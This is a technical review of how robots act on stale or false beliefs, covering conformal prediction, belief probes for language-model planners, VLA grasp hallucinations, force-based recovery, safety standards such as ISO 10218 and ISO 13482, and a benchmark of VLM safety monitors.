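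How well the rule works depends on how accurately the robot estimates p, and a model's stated confidence may be a poor estimate. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a threshold instead of relying on stated confidence alone.

1. The designer collects n past tasks with known right answers, called the calibration set.
2. For each task, the software computes a score that is high if the model gave the right answer little confidence.
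3. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the error rate the designer will accept.
4. In a new task, it keeps every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 past tasks and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the new task comes from the same source as the old ones, its right answer's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The remaining options therefore include the right answer at least 95% of the time, whatever model produced the confidence values.

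*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, applied conformal prediction to robots in a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes several next steps, and conformal prediction removes the implausible ones. If one step remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. *CPNav* (2026) applies the method to scores from a vision-language model to decide which way a robot should move as it searches for an object in an unfamiliar place.

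A lower error rate requires more calibration data. To limit the error rate to 0.25%, the threshold for a glass worth 400 looks, the designer needs at least 399 past tasks for calibration. With fewer, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list, so the software keeps every option and the robot always asks.

The robot also has to ask about the right thing. "Which counter do you mean?" clears up an ambiguous instruction, but the robot will still use the old position of whichever counter the person picks. "Is the island still by the window?" would expose the stale belief. Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, point out that few robot memory systems use confidence, and those that do apply it to the final output and not to individual memory entries.

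The UQ-DAAAM system gives every remembered object an uncertainty score. A vision-language model describes the object from three recorded views, and the score rises when the descriptions disagree or the model assigns low probability to its own words. In one case, the model described the same object as a trash can, a catch basin and a water valve. After two more views, the system labeled it a concrete block.

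UQ-DAAAM requests extra views of an object if its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold, which is set on separate data to pick out the most uncertain fifth of objects. This resembles conformal prediction but doesn't limit the error rate, because the threshold comes from the distribution of scores, not from known mistakes. With up to two extra views per object, 92.3% of the uncertain objects fell below the threshold, compared with 34.2% when the system chose objects by the quality of their existing views and 5.6% when it chose them at random. UQ-DAAAM selects objects by the same score that this comparison measures, so the accuracy of its answers is a fairer test. Accuracy on descriptive questions about the robot's surroundings rose from 71.1% to 76.1%.

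Zhang and colleagues also prove that a higher-quality view is at least as likely to reduce the score as a lower-quality one, but the proof assumes that better views tend to produce descriptions that fit the existing ones. The proof doesn't address whether the object is still there. The extra views come from images the robot has already recorded, so three matching descriptions of the kitchen island from 10:00 would give a low score at 10:25 even if the island had been moved since.

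Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. Suppose staff collected the calibration tasks in a kitchen where they put everything back before each run. In a real home, someone has moved the counter in one task in ten, but the robot still works from its old photograph. The model's confidence stays the same because its input hasn't changed, so the robot asks no more questions than it did in the laboratory. If it fails all the tasks with a moved counter and still succeeds on 95% of the rest, its error rate almost triples, from 5% to 14.5%.

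Adding tasks to the calibration set in which someone had moved things on the counter would restore the 95%. But if such tasks made up a tenth of the set, the threshold would fall among tasks in which the model assigned almost no confidence to the right answer. The software would then keep nearly every option, and the robot would ask even about counters that nobody had touched. If the score also took the age of the sighting into account, the robot could ask mainly when its information was old. The designer would still have to recalibrate whenever the household began to move things more often.

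## Learned planners and policies that do not check the result

A rule that tells a robot to look again or ask works only if the software records each belief, such as "island by the window", as an entry that can expire. Many newer robots have no such entries. A language model that plans a robot's steps receives a transcript of past actions and observations and writes the next action. With such a planner, as with a VLA, whatever the robot treats as true about the counter or the gripper is spread across the numbers inside a neural network, where an auditor can't look it up.

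An auditor can still infer the belief by changing the room and watching what the robot does. This shows what the robot acts on but not why. A probe, which measures the network's outputs or internal activity to try to determine what the network represents, may show why if what it measures drives the action.

### Asking a language model what it believes

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied language models in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the model reads short descriptions of its surroundings and replies with typed commands. In a typical failure, the description mentions a knife on the table, but the model writes that it still needs to find a knife and searches elsewhere. The researchers call this observational neglect and report that it was the main kind of failure in unsuccessful runs, both for models they had only prompted and for models they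 had trained on the tasks.

The probe works in four steps.

1. The researchers take the transcript up to a chosen moment and append a yes/no question about one fact, such as "Is the key currently in the box?"
2. The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The researchers subtract the score for "no" from the score for "yes".
3. They ask the same question with an empty transcript and subtract that result, because some questions invite a "yes" whatever has happened.
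4. They reverse the sign if the true answer is "no".

With h for the transcript, q for the question, ℓ for the scores and y for the truth (+1 for yes, −1 for no), the result is

A = y × { [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)] }

Suppose "yes" leads by 2.0 with the transcript and by 0.5 without it. The transcript has moved the model 1.5 towards "yes". If the key is not in the box, A is −1.5, which means the model's belief is wrong. The further A is from zero, the more confident the model appears.

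Wang and colleagues checked the probe in 100 sampled cases by comparing its answers with the reasoning the model wrote next. The two agreed 96% of the time when the reasoning implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes". The probe therefore tracks what the model is about to write, though this doesn't prove that the written reasoning determines the action.

### A belief formed by acting

Wang and colleagues then collected 100 cases of observational neglect from two kinds of trained model and probed each case at three moments. Before the action, A was close to zero, so the model had no strong belief. After the action but before the model received the result, A was strongly negative. After the model received the result, A rose slightly but stayed below zero. The researchers call this failure to update "belief inertia".

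The way the researchers chose their cases largely explains the last of these measurements. They picked 100 cases in which the model's reasoning ignored the observation, and the probe nearly always agrees with the reasoning, so it was almost certain to show a wrong belief after the observation. Because the cases were selected this way, they can't show how often models ignore what they observe.

The measurement before the result is more informative because it shows that the model formed a strong, false belief just by acting, without any evidence of what the action had done. The robot that recorded "cup held" without checking its grip made the same mistake.

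The models might have missed the observation because the transcript was long, so the researchers repeated the test with only the last two turns. The belief stayed wrong in 95% of the cases. When the researchers added a description of the household's true state to the transcript, the probed belief became correct and the models completed markedly more of the tasks. The models could evidently plan well enough once they had the right belief, although some of the improvement may have come from facts in the description that were missing from the neglected observation.

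### Making the model compare expectation and result

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), makes the model write three things before it chooses an action.

1. Estimate: what it expected its last action to do.
2. Verify: whether the new observation confirms or contradicts that expectation.
3. Update: a short description of the current state, such as where the robot is, what it is holding and what it knows about the objects that matter for the task.

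The description carries over to the next turn, so the belief is at least written down where an auditor can read it.

The researchers added EVU to nine combinations of model and method and tested each on two sets of tasks from each of three text simulations, including ALFWorld. Success rates rose in all 54 comparisons, by an average of 3.3 percentage points for prompted models and 10.4 for trained ones. On the 134 ALFWorld tasks that did not appear in training, the rate rose from 47.6% to 49.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, a large model that already reasoned before each action, and from 70.8% to 79.1% for a model with 3 billion parameters that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. These gains amount to about 3 and 11 extra tasks.

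More reasoning alone does not explain the difference. When DeepSeek V3.2 had to reflect several times before acting, it wrote more words than with EVU but succeeded in only 46.3% of tasks. Shortening the transcript probably explains more. On unseen tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, EVU scored 70.8% and MEM1, a method that only summarises the history, scored 64.9%. The trained 3-billion-parameter model also scored 70.8% with EVU, and 52.8% without it. If MEM1 used the same model, summarising accounts for about two thirds of the improvement, and comparing expectation with result accounts for the rest.

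The first step is also flawed, because the model writes its expectation after it has received the new observation and can adjust one to fit the other. Wang and colleagues' equation for the estimate includes the new observation as an input, and they use a single prompt to get both what the model expected and what it saw. Yet they attribute EVU's success to the model predicting the outcome before it observes the new state. A stricter version would have the model write the expectation when it issues the command and give it the result only afterwards.

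All these tests used text alone. The simulator gives the model a description of what is on the table and returns "Nothing happened" if a command is invalid. A robot gets no such message when its gripper closes beside a cup. It needs a detector that can distinguish an empty gripper from a full one, and if the detector is wrong, EVU will compare the expectation with a false report. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sparse or noisy feedback could make the updates unstable.

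### A state record for a factory robot

*VLM-DEWM* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness in factory robots that use a VLM as a planner. In one example, the robot remembers one part at a station but finds two identical ones when it arrives, because someone has restocked. In another, a part falls somewhere the camera can't see. A planner whose only memory is the images and text in its prompt can easily lose track of the parts in both cases, and the error then affects every later step.

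Their system uses a separate program, instead of the VLM, to keep track of each object's position, relations such as "part on tray", progress through the task and the current phase of the interaction, such as "holding the blue block". For every step, the VLM must output the action, its preconditions, its expected effects and a confidence level. The program checks the preconditions against its record before the robot moves, and the expected effects against new sensor data afterwards.

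| Action | Result the program looks for | Signal that cancels the update |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a part | The part moves with the gripper | The gripper's width shows that the part has slipped |
| Put a part down | The part lies still at the intended place | The force is too high, which suggests a collision |
| Insert one part into another | The two parts have the intended relative position | The torque is too high or the motion stalls |

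If a check fails, the program restores the previous entry, as a database does when a transaction fails. This is safe for a database because its old entries are still correct, but a robot's old entry may be wrong too. If a part slips out of the gripper on the way to the next station, it is neither in the gripper nor back on the table, so restoring the old entry would replace one false belief with another. The robot also has to find out where the part went. Tang and colleagues therefore include a diagnosis step that compares the expected state with the observed one and passes the differences to the VLM for a new plan.

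They report that the system tracked the state correctly 93% of the time in exploration tasks, compared with 56% for other VLM systems with memory. The rate of recovery from failures rose from below 5% to 95%. The first result comes from simulation, where the researchers gave the software perfect object outlines and positions, so it measures record-keeping and not vision. The second comes from 60 trials with a physical Franka arm. In 20 of them, the researchers caused a failure by making a part slip, adding an obstacle or moving the target. A 95% rate would mean 19 recoveries in those 20. This is a large improvement, but it covers three kinds of failure that the designers knew about in advance, in a workcell where they had computer models of the parts.

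### Reaching for an object that is gone

A VLA doesn't output its reasoning, so researchers have mostly studied its beliefs by changing the scene. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time. LIBERO's test scenes differ from its training scenes only by tiny shifts in the objects' positions.

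In one task, the robot must pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues took the bottle away, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup in the scene instead, the robot picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the arm made nearly the same motion as before. These are individual demonstrations, and the paper gives no rates for them.

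The success rates of two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero once the object was more than about 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator. A newer model, π0.5, still had some success up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did.

The belief that the bottle is there resembles a default assumption more than a stale belief. The robot had never observed a bottle in the changed scene, but every training demonstration had one in the same place, and nothing in the network required a check against the current image. An expiry time on sightings would not help, because there was no sighting to expire.

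### Carrying on with an empty gripper

A robot can also miss an object that is present and carry on as if it had picked it up. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this state hallucination and distinguish three stages. In simulation, they tested OpenVLA with altered lighting and backgrounds, and π0.5 on kitchen tasks, and counted how many runs contained each stage.

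| Stage | What the robot does | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Closes the gripper in free space without touching the object | 70.0% | 39.0% |
| Transport | Keeps the gripper closed and moves towards the destination without the object | 38.0% | 7.6% |
| Place | Opens the empty gripper at the destination | 16.0% | 1.9% |

The definition of the first stage leaves out attempts in which the gripper touches the object and then slips. A gripper that closes on air may still just have been poorly aimed. The transport stage is better evidence that the robot acts as if it is holding the object, since moving the gripper to a plate makes sense only if there is something in it. Failures at the transport stage were five times as common with OpenVLA as with π0.5. The two models faced different tasks, so the table doesn't show which would do better on the same tasks.

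Lee and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image influences the next motion. In runs that completed the task without any hallucination, attention was concentrated on the gripper and the target object. In failed runs with a hallucination, it was weaker there and spread into the background. The researchers illustrate this correlation with representative runs. Weak attention to the gripper might cause the error, or both might result from an unfamiliar scene.

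Physical robots make similar errors. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested three VLAs and an older imitation-learning method, ACT, on a low-cost arm. Each had 20 attempts at each of four tasks, for a total of 320 runs. Yu and Qiu labelled a failure "state mismatch" if the robot acted on a wrong assumption, for example by continuing after a failed grasp.

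| Policy | Successful runs | Failed runs with a state mismatch | Recoveries after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 of 80 | 98% | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 | 70% | 1 of 31 |
| Wall-X | 41 of 80 | 62% | 8 of 39 |
| π0.5 | 45 of 80 | 46% | 8 of 26 |

The task made a big difference. When the robot had to pack several objects into a box, all 59 failed runs had a state mismatch, whichever policy was in control. Each object the robot fails to pack leaves the scene further from what the rest of its motions require.

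These percentages don't show how many failures a wrong belief caused. Yu and Qiu say they gave each failed run one main cause, but their categories add up to far more than 100%, so runs must have received several labels. More than 90% of each policy's failures also involved an unstable grasp. In many cases the robot probably lost the object first and then acted as if it were still holding it.

### False belief or memorised motion

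A robot may carry an empty gripper to a plate because its network wrongly represents the gripper as holding the bowl. Or the network may not represent whether the gripper is holding the bowl, and the arm's position may trigger the next part of a learned motion.

In *FoRe*, Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible, unproven reason why a policy may go on to the transport motion after a failed grasp. In successful demonstrations, the arm rises from the table only with an object in the gripper. The arm's position therefore predicts the next motion as well as the object does, and a network can learn to use the position alone. After a failed grasp, the raised arm is in much the same position as after a successful one, so the policy produces the transport motion. It also has few examples of a second attempt to learn from, because most demonstrations succeed the first time.

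The nearly unchanged motions in LIBERO-PRO fit this account well. If a robot reaches for the same place with or without a bottle, and with or without a meaningful instruction, it does not seem to be using a belief about the bottle that evidence could correct. ACT's high rate of state mismatch also fits, since ACT learns by copying demonstrations and has no prior training on images and text.

Memorised motion doesn't fully explain these models' behaviour. In the kitchen simulation, π0.5 closed its gripper on air in 39.0% of runs but carried the empty gripper onward in only 7.6%. If it had been replaying a fixed motion, the two figures should have been close. Even OpenVLA sometimes recovered, completing the task after a hallucination in 10% of its runs.

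A false belief better explains the errors of language-model planners, because a correct description of the household changed what they did. For VLAs, the evidence so far points more towards memorised motion, especially in OpenVLA and π0, with π0.5 somewhere in between. Either way, the robot acts as though the bowl were in its gripper, but the cause affects how to fix the error. Better information helps only if the network uses it, so a sharper image of an empty gripper will not improve a policy that ignores the gripper camera.

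### Retraining the policy

Lee and colleagues tried to remove the behaviour from the network itself. Their method, SOUL, starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the policy's internal activity down into 4,096 features, of which at most 100 are active for any one patch of the image. The researchers then look for features that are active in the wrong runs. If m is a feature's average peak activity in a group of runs, its hallucination score is

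s = m(failed with hallucination) − ½ × [m(clean success) + m(failed without hallucination)]

Suppose a feature of the gripper region averages 0.8 in failures with a hallucination, 0.1 in clean successes and 0.3 in other failures. Its score is 0.6, which makes it a candidate for suppression. The full selection rule adds terms that favour features rare in other failures and in successes. The researchers adjusted the policy to suppress the top five combinations of feature and image region and to strengthen another five that were typical of success.

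Averaged over the two simulated settings, hallucinations fell from 55.0% to 33.5% of runs, and clean successes rose from 27.5% to 52.2%. OpenVLA carried an empty gripper in 20% of runs, down from 38%. A cruder method, which trained the policy away from its actions in the failed runs, made hallucinations more common, and OpenVLA no longer completed any task. The comparison does not include ordinary further training on the successful runs, so it does not show how much of the gain depended on finding the features.

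SOUL's success doesn't prove that the features represent a false belief. An empty gripper looks different from a full one, so some features would differ between failed and successful runs even if the policy had no belief about the object. Including failures without hallucination in the score reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Lee and colleagues also tested SOUL on a physical Franka arm, in 50 runs across both models. Clean successes rose by 20 percentage points and failures with a hallucination fell by 22. In their analysis of what changed, 11% of the behaviour that had been correct before was no longer correct. After such a change, a builder would have to repeat the tests the robot had passed as well as those it had failed.

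Another approach is to show the policy how to recover. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let six policies attempt the LIBERO tasks and used 2,178 of the scenes in which the policies failed as new starting points. In one failure, the robot missed a black bowl and moved its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. The researchers sorted the scenes by what the robot would have to do to complete the task. The last column gives the range, across four groups of tasks, of the best result any policy achieved.

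| Level | What recovery requires | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the failed action | 39% to 57% |
| 2 | Adapt the action to an object that has shifted slightly | 13% to 42% |
| 3 | Restore the object first, for example by setting it upright | 9% to 35% |
| 4 | Clear away something else that blocks the task | 0% to 12% |

Many of the published results for two of the policies, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, are identical to the decimal. This suggests an error in the table and makes the upper row especially uncertain. The general decline is also clear in the other policies' results.

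Human operators then recorded 3,184 demonstrations of recovery, and the researchers added them to the training data of two policies. The recovery rate of GR00T N1.5 rose from 17.8% to 21.2%. OpenVLA-OFT's rose to 25.4%, from either 20.8% (the figure in the paper's text) or 23.0% (the average of its published results). Results on the standard tasks, where policies also make mistakes along the way, barely changed. GR00T went from 86.5% to 87.2% and OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1% to 96.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy must also recognise a failure as it happens, and demonstrations that start after the failure may not teach this.

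The policies scored higher in versions that were given earlier camera frames to compare with the current scene. OpenVLA-OFT reached 26.8% and GR00T 18.9%. But the paper's appendix indicates that these versions had also trained on the recovery demonstrations. If so, the frames themselves raised OpenVLA-OFT's score by 1.4 points and lowered GR00T's by 2.3.

Changing how many motions a VLA produces at a time was simpler and had a more consistent effect. A VLA usually produces several, and the robot carries them out without using new images. The policies recovered less often as Liu and colleagues increased the number from 4 to 32. At 20 motions per second, the robot can't respond to anything its camera detects for 1.6 seconds with 32 motions, compared with 0.2 seconds with 4. All these tests were in simulation, where looking again takes only computing time.

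### Evidence from touch

Peng and colleagues use a small controller outside the policy to decide when to retry. It uses the command sent to the gripper and the force on the gripper, corrected for the arm's acceleration. If the command is "grasp" and the force is above a threshold, the robot has touched something and can start to carry it. If the force drops below the threshold during transport while the command is still "grasp", the robot has lost the object, and the controller switches to a retry. Including the command prevents the controller from treating every deliberate release as an accident.

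The controller uses three policies. One approaches and grasps the object, one carries and places it, and the third retries the grasp. To train the third, the researchers put the simulated arm in positions from the start of a successful transport but left the object on the table. An ordinary policy would continue the transport in these situations. The retry policy earned a reward only if it grasped the object and the force stayed steady as the arm lifted it.

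The researchers tested this on a version of LIBERO with a suction gripper, using 50 runs for each of 22 tasks. The success rate rose from 69.2% to 87.6% for a policy called VLA-Adapter and from 85.9% to 92.4% for π0.5. With the usual two-fingered gripper, VLA-Adapter rose from 91.0% to 98.6% and π0.5 from 92.1% to 98.3%. CycleVLA, which uses a VLM to decide when to go back a step, did almost as well with the two-fingered gripper, at 97.6% and 97.9%. On physical robots, Peng and colleagues report gains of 25.0 and 21.7 percentage points. These figures reflect the separate policies and the retry training as well as the force check.

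A force sensor detects only whether the gripper is carrying a load. It can't distinguish the right cup from the wrong one, and a paper napkin may weigh too little to exceed the threshold, which the researchers set by hand for each robot. But the sensor's reading is much better evidence of a load than the arm's position, because an empty gripper carries no load wherever the arm is.

| Remedy | What reveals the error while the robot works | Main result | Physical robot |
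|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate-Verify-Update | The model's own written comparison | Success from 70.8% to 79.1% for a trained model | No |
| VLM-DEWM | A separate program compares expected and observed states | Recovery from below 5% to 95% | Yes |
| SOUL | Nothing new, since only the policy changes | Hallucinations from 55.0% to 33.5% | Yes |
| Recovery demonstrations | Nothing new, since only the training data changes | Recovery from 17.8% to 21.2% for GR00T | No |
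| FoRe | A drop in force while the gripper should be holding something | Success from 69.2% to 87.6% for VLA-Adapter | Yes |

The tasks and starting points differ too much to rank the remedies by these numbers. But a check outside the learned model has an advantage in principle, because it can work even when the model ignores the evidence. It also produces records, such as a log of the gripper command, force and time, that an auditor can use to see what the robot had reason to believe about its grip, even if nobody can interpret the policy.

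None of the five methods would reliably keep the robot from dropping the glass where the island used to be. Estimate-Verify-Update compares the expected result with the actual one after the gripper has opened. VLM-DEWM checks conditions before an action, but against its own record, which may still show the island by the window if the robot has not looked since 10:00. SOUL and the recovery demonstrations add no check. FoRe detects the loss of an object during transport but does not check for a surface before release.

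A builder could use the same force sensor for that test by lowering the glass until the counter supports its weight. But FoRe's controller would then register a closed gripper with no load, which it treats as a dropped object, and would start a retry. To distinguish the two cases, the controller would also need to check whether the glass is still between the fingers, for instance by measuring the gap between them.

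## Limiting harm when a belief is wrong

A force sensor can catch a learned policy's mistake because its reading doesn't depend on the policy's beliefs. Every protective function, meaning any part of a machine whose job is to prevent injury, should likewise not rely on the belief whose errors it guards against. If the warehouse robot's emergency braking used the same map as its path planner, it wouldn't stop the robot in an aisle that the map wrongly showed as clear.

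A light curtain, a row of light beams between two posts, triggers a stop when someone's arm breaks a beam, whatever the robot's map contains. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such protection around a Unitree G1 humanoid. A conveyor encloses most of the robot's work cell, and a light curtain covers the open side. The curtain signals a separate fail-safe controller, which sends the stop command to the robot by radio. The robot also stops if the radio link fails.

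The G1 has its own laser-based obstacle stop, but Ding and colleagues leave it out of their safety argument because its reliability and independence are unproven. After any stop, the robot stays still until someone has cleared the curtain and confirmed the restart by hand. The forklift that killed the dock coordinator had no such restart rule for ordinary obstacle stops.

Engineers measure the reliability of such a chain by its probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example in which the probabilities for an emergency-stop button and its controller total about 6 in a billion, or one dangerous failure in roughly 19,000 years of operation. That figure covers equipment faults, but not a light curtain installed in the wrong place.

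### Enough distance to stop

Where a barrier would get in the way of the work, a factory can use speed and separation monitoring, which slows the robot as people approach. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner monitors an inner and an outer zone. The arm runs at normal speed while the outer zone is clear, slows steadily as a person gets closer, and stops when the person enters the inner zone. If the zones end 1 m and 3 m from the robot, the arm runs at half speed when a person is 2 m away.

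The inner zone has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, gives a formula for this protective separation distance, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example with a required distance of 1.90 m. Its figures are consistent with a person approaching at 1.6 m/s and a robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². The table shows how the terms could add up to that distance. The reaction time of 0.2 seconds and the last three allowances are assumed values.

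| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 1.12 m |
| S_r | The robot's travel before its brakes act | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 m |
| S_s | The robot's travel while braking | 1.0² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m |
| C | How far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
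| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.03 m |
| S_p | Total | 1.90 m |

The first three terms also set the speed limit at a blind corner, but here the robot measures the distance to a person its sensor has detected.

The formula's inputs can go stale too, even though it doesn't use the robot's map. Brakes wear, loads get heavier and dust collects on sensors. In the example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, the reaction time grows by 0.06 seconds, braking weakens to 1.2 m/s² and the allowance for sensing error grows by 0.10 m. The required distance rises to about 2.86 m, and weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase. A person 2.0 m away is then 0.86 m too close, but a controller that still uses the old required distance treats 2.0 m as safe.

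One safeguard is to assume the worst case from the start. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional-safety standards require validated worst-case reaction times. Longer assumed reaction times require larger distances between people and the robot, which cause more stops. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reduces these stops by surrounding each link of the arm with a stop zone that grows as the robot speeds up and shrinks as it slows. In the paper's tests, this monitoring added 11% to production time compared with a run in which nobody interrupted the robot.

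### When contact is allowed

A robot that hands someone a cup can't keep 1.90 m away. Power and force limiting allows it to touch people but restricts how hard it can hit them. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the rule as a cap on the kinetic energy transferred in a collision. The calculation treats the struck body part as a spring with stiffness k that can safely take a force of F_max. Such a spring can absorb F_max²/(2k), which limits the robot's speed to

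v_max = F_max / √(μk), where μ = m_r × m_h / (m_r + m_h)

Here m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose, using illustrative numbers rather than limits from the specification, that the force limit is 100 N, the stiffness 50,000 N/m, the robot's effective mass 6 kg and the body part's 3 kg. Then μ is 2 kg and the top permitted speed is 0.32 m/s. If the robot picks up a load that doubles its effective mass, the top permitted speed falls to 0.29 m/s, so a controller that wrongly treats the gripper as empty will let the arm move too fast.

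ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force, because a push that is harmless from a padded forearm can injure someone if a sharp edge delivers it. Force limits suit homes because they protect a person the robot has failed to detect. They don't prevent injuries from boiling water or broken glass, however gently the robot moves.

### Which standards apply in 2026

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its revised edition came out in February 2025, according to The Robot Report. The consultancy IBF Solutions says the second part now includes the contents of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification, and covers three types of collaboration: guiding the robot by hand, monitoring its distance from people, and limiting its power and force. ANSI still sells the 2016 specification in its *Collaborative Industrial Robotic Package*, but a factory designing a new robot cell should start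 from the 2025 standard.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 10218-1, the first part of the safety standard for industrial robots, excludes consumer products for domestic use and applications involving mobile platforms, so it covers neither the household robot nor the warehouse robot. Driverless warehouse vehicles have their own standard, ISO 3691-4.

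ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for homes. The edition in force is still ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which applies to mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. Its requirements cover inherently safe design, protective measures, information for users and physical contact between robots and people.

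A revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers commercial service robots. It reached the final-draft stage in July 2025 but was still awaiting approval in June 2026, so it had not replaced the 2014 edition. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticizes the proposed update, saying it sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement.

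Lee's point about testing is partly about where the methods appear, since ISO publishes tests for the existing standard in a companion document. But that document lets the manufacturer choose the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment. If the assessment leaves out the possibility that someone moves a counter, the robot may never be tested for it.

These standards leave a gap for humanoids. IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable without active control. Work on a standard for industrial robots that have to balance began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported that the standard was still under committee review in September 2026. The draft, ISO's *Robotics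 — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, excludes home use and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482.

### Setting the glass down by touch

A builder can protect the glass before any of these standards is finished. The robot should let go only when a surface is supporting the glass, whatever position it has stored for the island. Suppose the island's stored height is 90 cm, the glass weighs 3 N (about 300 g) and the robot has a force sensor in its wrist. A guarded placement could work as follows.

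1. The robot pauses with the base of the glass at 95 cm and checks that the sensor registers 3 N. A reading of zero would mean that it is no longer holding the glass.
2. It lowers the glass at 1 cm/s until the reading changes by 1 N, which suggests contact.
3. It accepts contact only between 88 and 92 cm. If the glass touches something higher up, such as a chopping board or a hand, the robot stops and lifts it.
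4. It presses until the surface supports 5 N, the weight of the glass plus 2 N, and holds that force for half a second. If the glass sinks by more than 2 mm, the robot lifts it again.
5. It loosens its fingers slightly, checks that the glass stays upright and then lets go.
6. If it reaches 88 cm without contact, it stops, keeps hold of the glass, raises it and looks for the counter.

When the island is gone, the robot reaches 88 cm after seven seconds and is still holding the glass. Because of its stale belief, it loses a few seconds and has to look again.

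The descent speed determines how hard the glass hits the surface. The table assumes that the robot takes 0.05 seconds to react, brakes at 1 m/s² and builds up 5 N of force for every millimetre it travels after detecting contact.

| Speed | Time for the 7 cm descent | Travel after detecting contact | Added force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm/s | 7 s | 0.6 mm | 3 N |
| 2 cm/s | 3.5 s | 1.2 mm | 6 N |
| 5 cm/s | 1.4 s | 3.8 mm | 19 N |
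| 10 cm/s | 0.7 s | 10 mm | 50 N |

At 10 cm/s, the robot could crack the glass or crush a finger against the worktop. Moving at 1 cm/s is safer, but a household may lose patience if every glass takes seven seconds. The robot can descend faster at first and slow down just above the height window, but the fast descent then relies on the stored height.

If the contact threshold is too low, the robot can mistake vibration or sloshing water for contact with the countertop. If it let go at that first sign of contact, it would drop the glass. Step 4 prevents this because pressing down on empty air produces no lasting support. If the threshold is too high, say 20 N, the robot presses much too hard before it reacts.

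The width of the height window involves a similar choice. With a window of 2 mm either side of the stored height, a 5 mm error in the arm's calibration would make the robot reject a good counter. If the window ran from 80 to 95 cm, the robot would mistake an upturned bowl for the counter.

The hardest case is a counter that has moved only slightly, so that the glass lands half over the edge. The height is right and the counter supports the glass, but the glass will tip when the robot lets go. If the 5 N support force acts 3 cm off centre, it produces a torque of 0.15 N·m at the wrist, which many wrist sensors can detect. Loosening the fingers slightly before opening them gives the robot another chance to detect the problem.

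The builder can put this check in the gripper's own controller, so that no planner or learned policy can open the fingers over empty space. The gripper still needs a manual release, because the check could otherwise keep it closed on someone's finger.

### Vision-language models as safety monitors

A VLM that watches the camera images might recognise dangers that touch can't reveal, such as a robot about to put a metal bowl in a microwave. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such monitors work, using 438 videos of robots doing something dangerous in a home. Some videos came from a physics simulator and others from a video generator. People marked when the dangerous action began, when it became too late to prevent the harm, and when the harm occurred. The best time for a warning is between the start of the action and 0.2 seconds before it becomes too late.

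| Monitor | Raised an alarm | Too early | At the best time | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0% | 53.9% | 22.2% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6% | 66.9% | 14.8% | 9.6% |
| HD-Guard | 86.5% | 24.9% | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 37.9% | 13.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51.4% | 10.7% | 7.3% | 55.5% |

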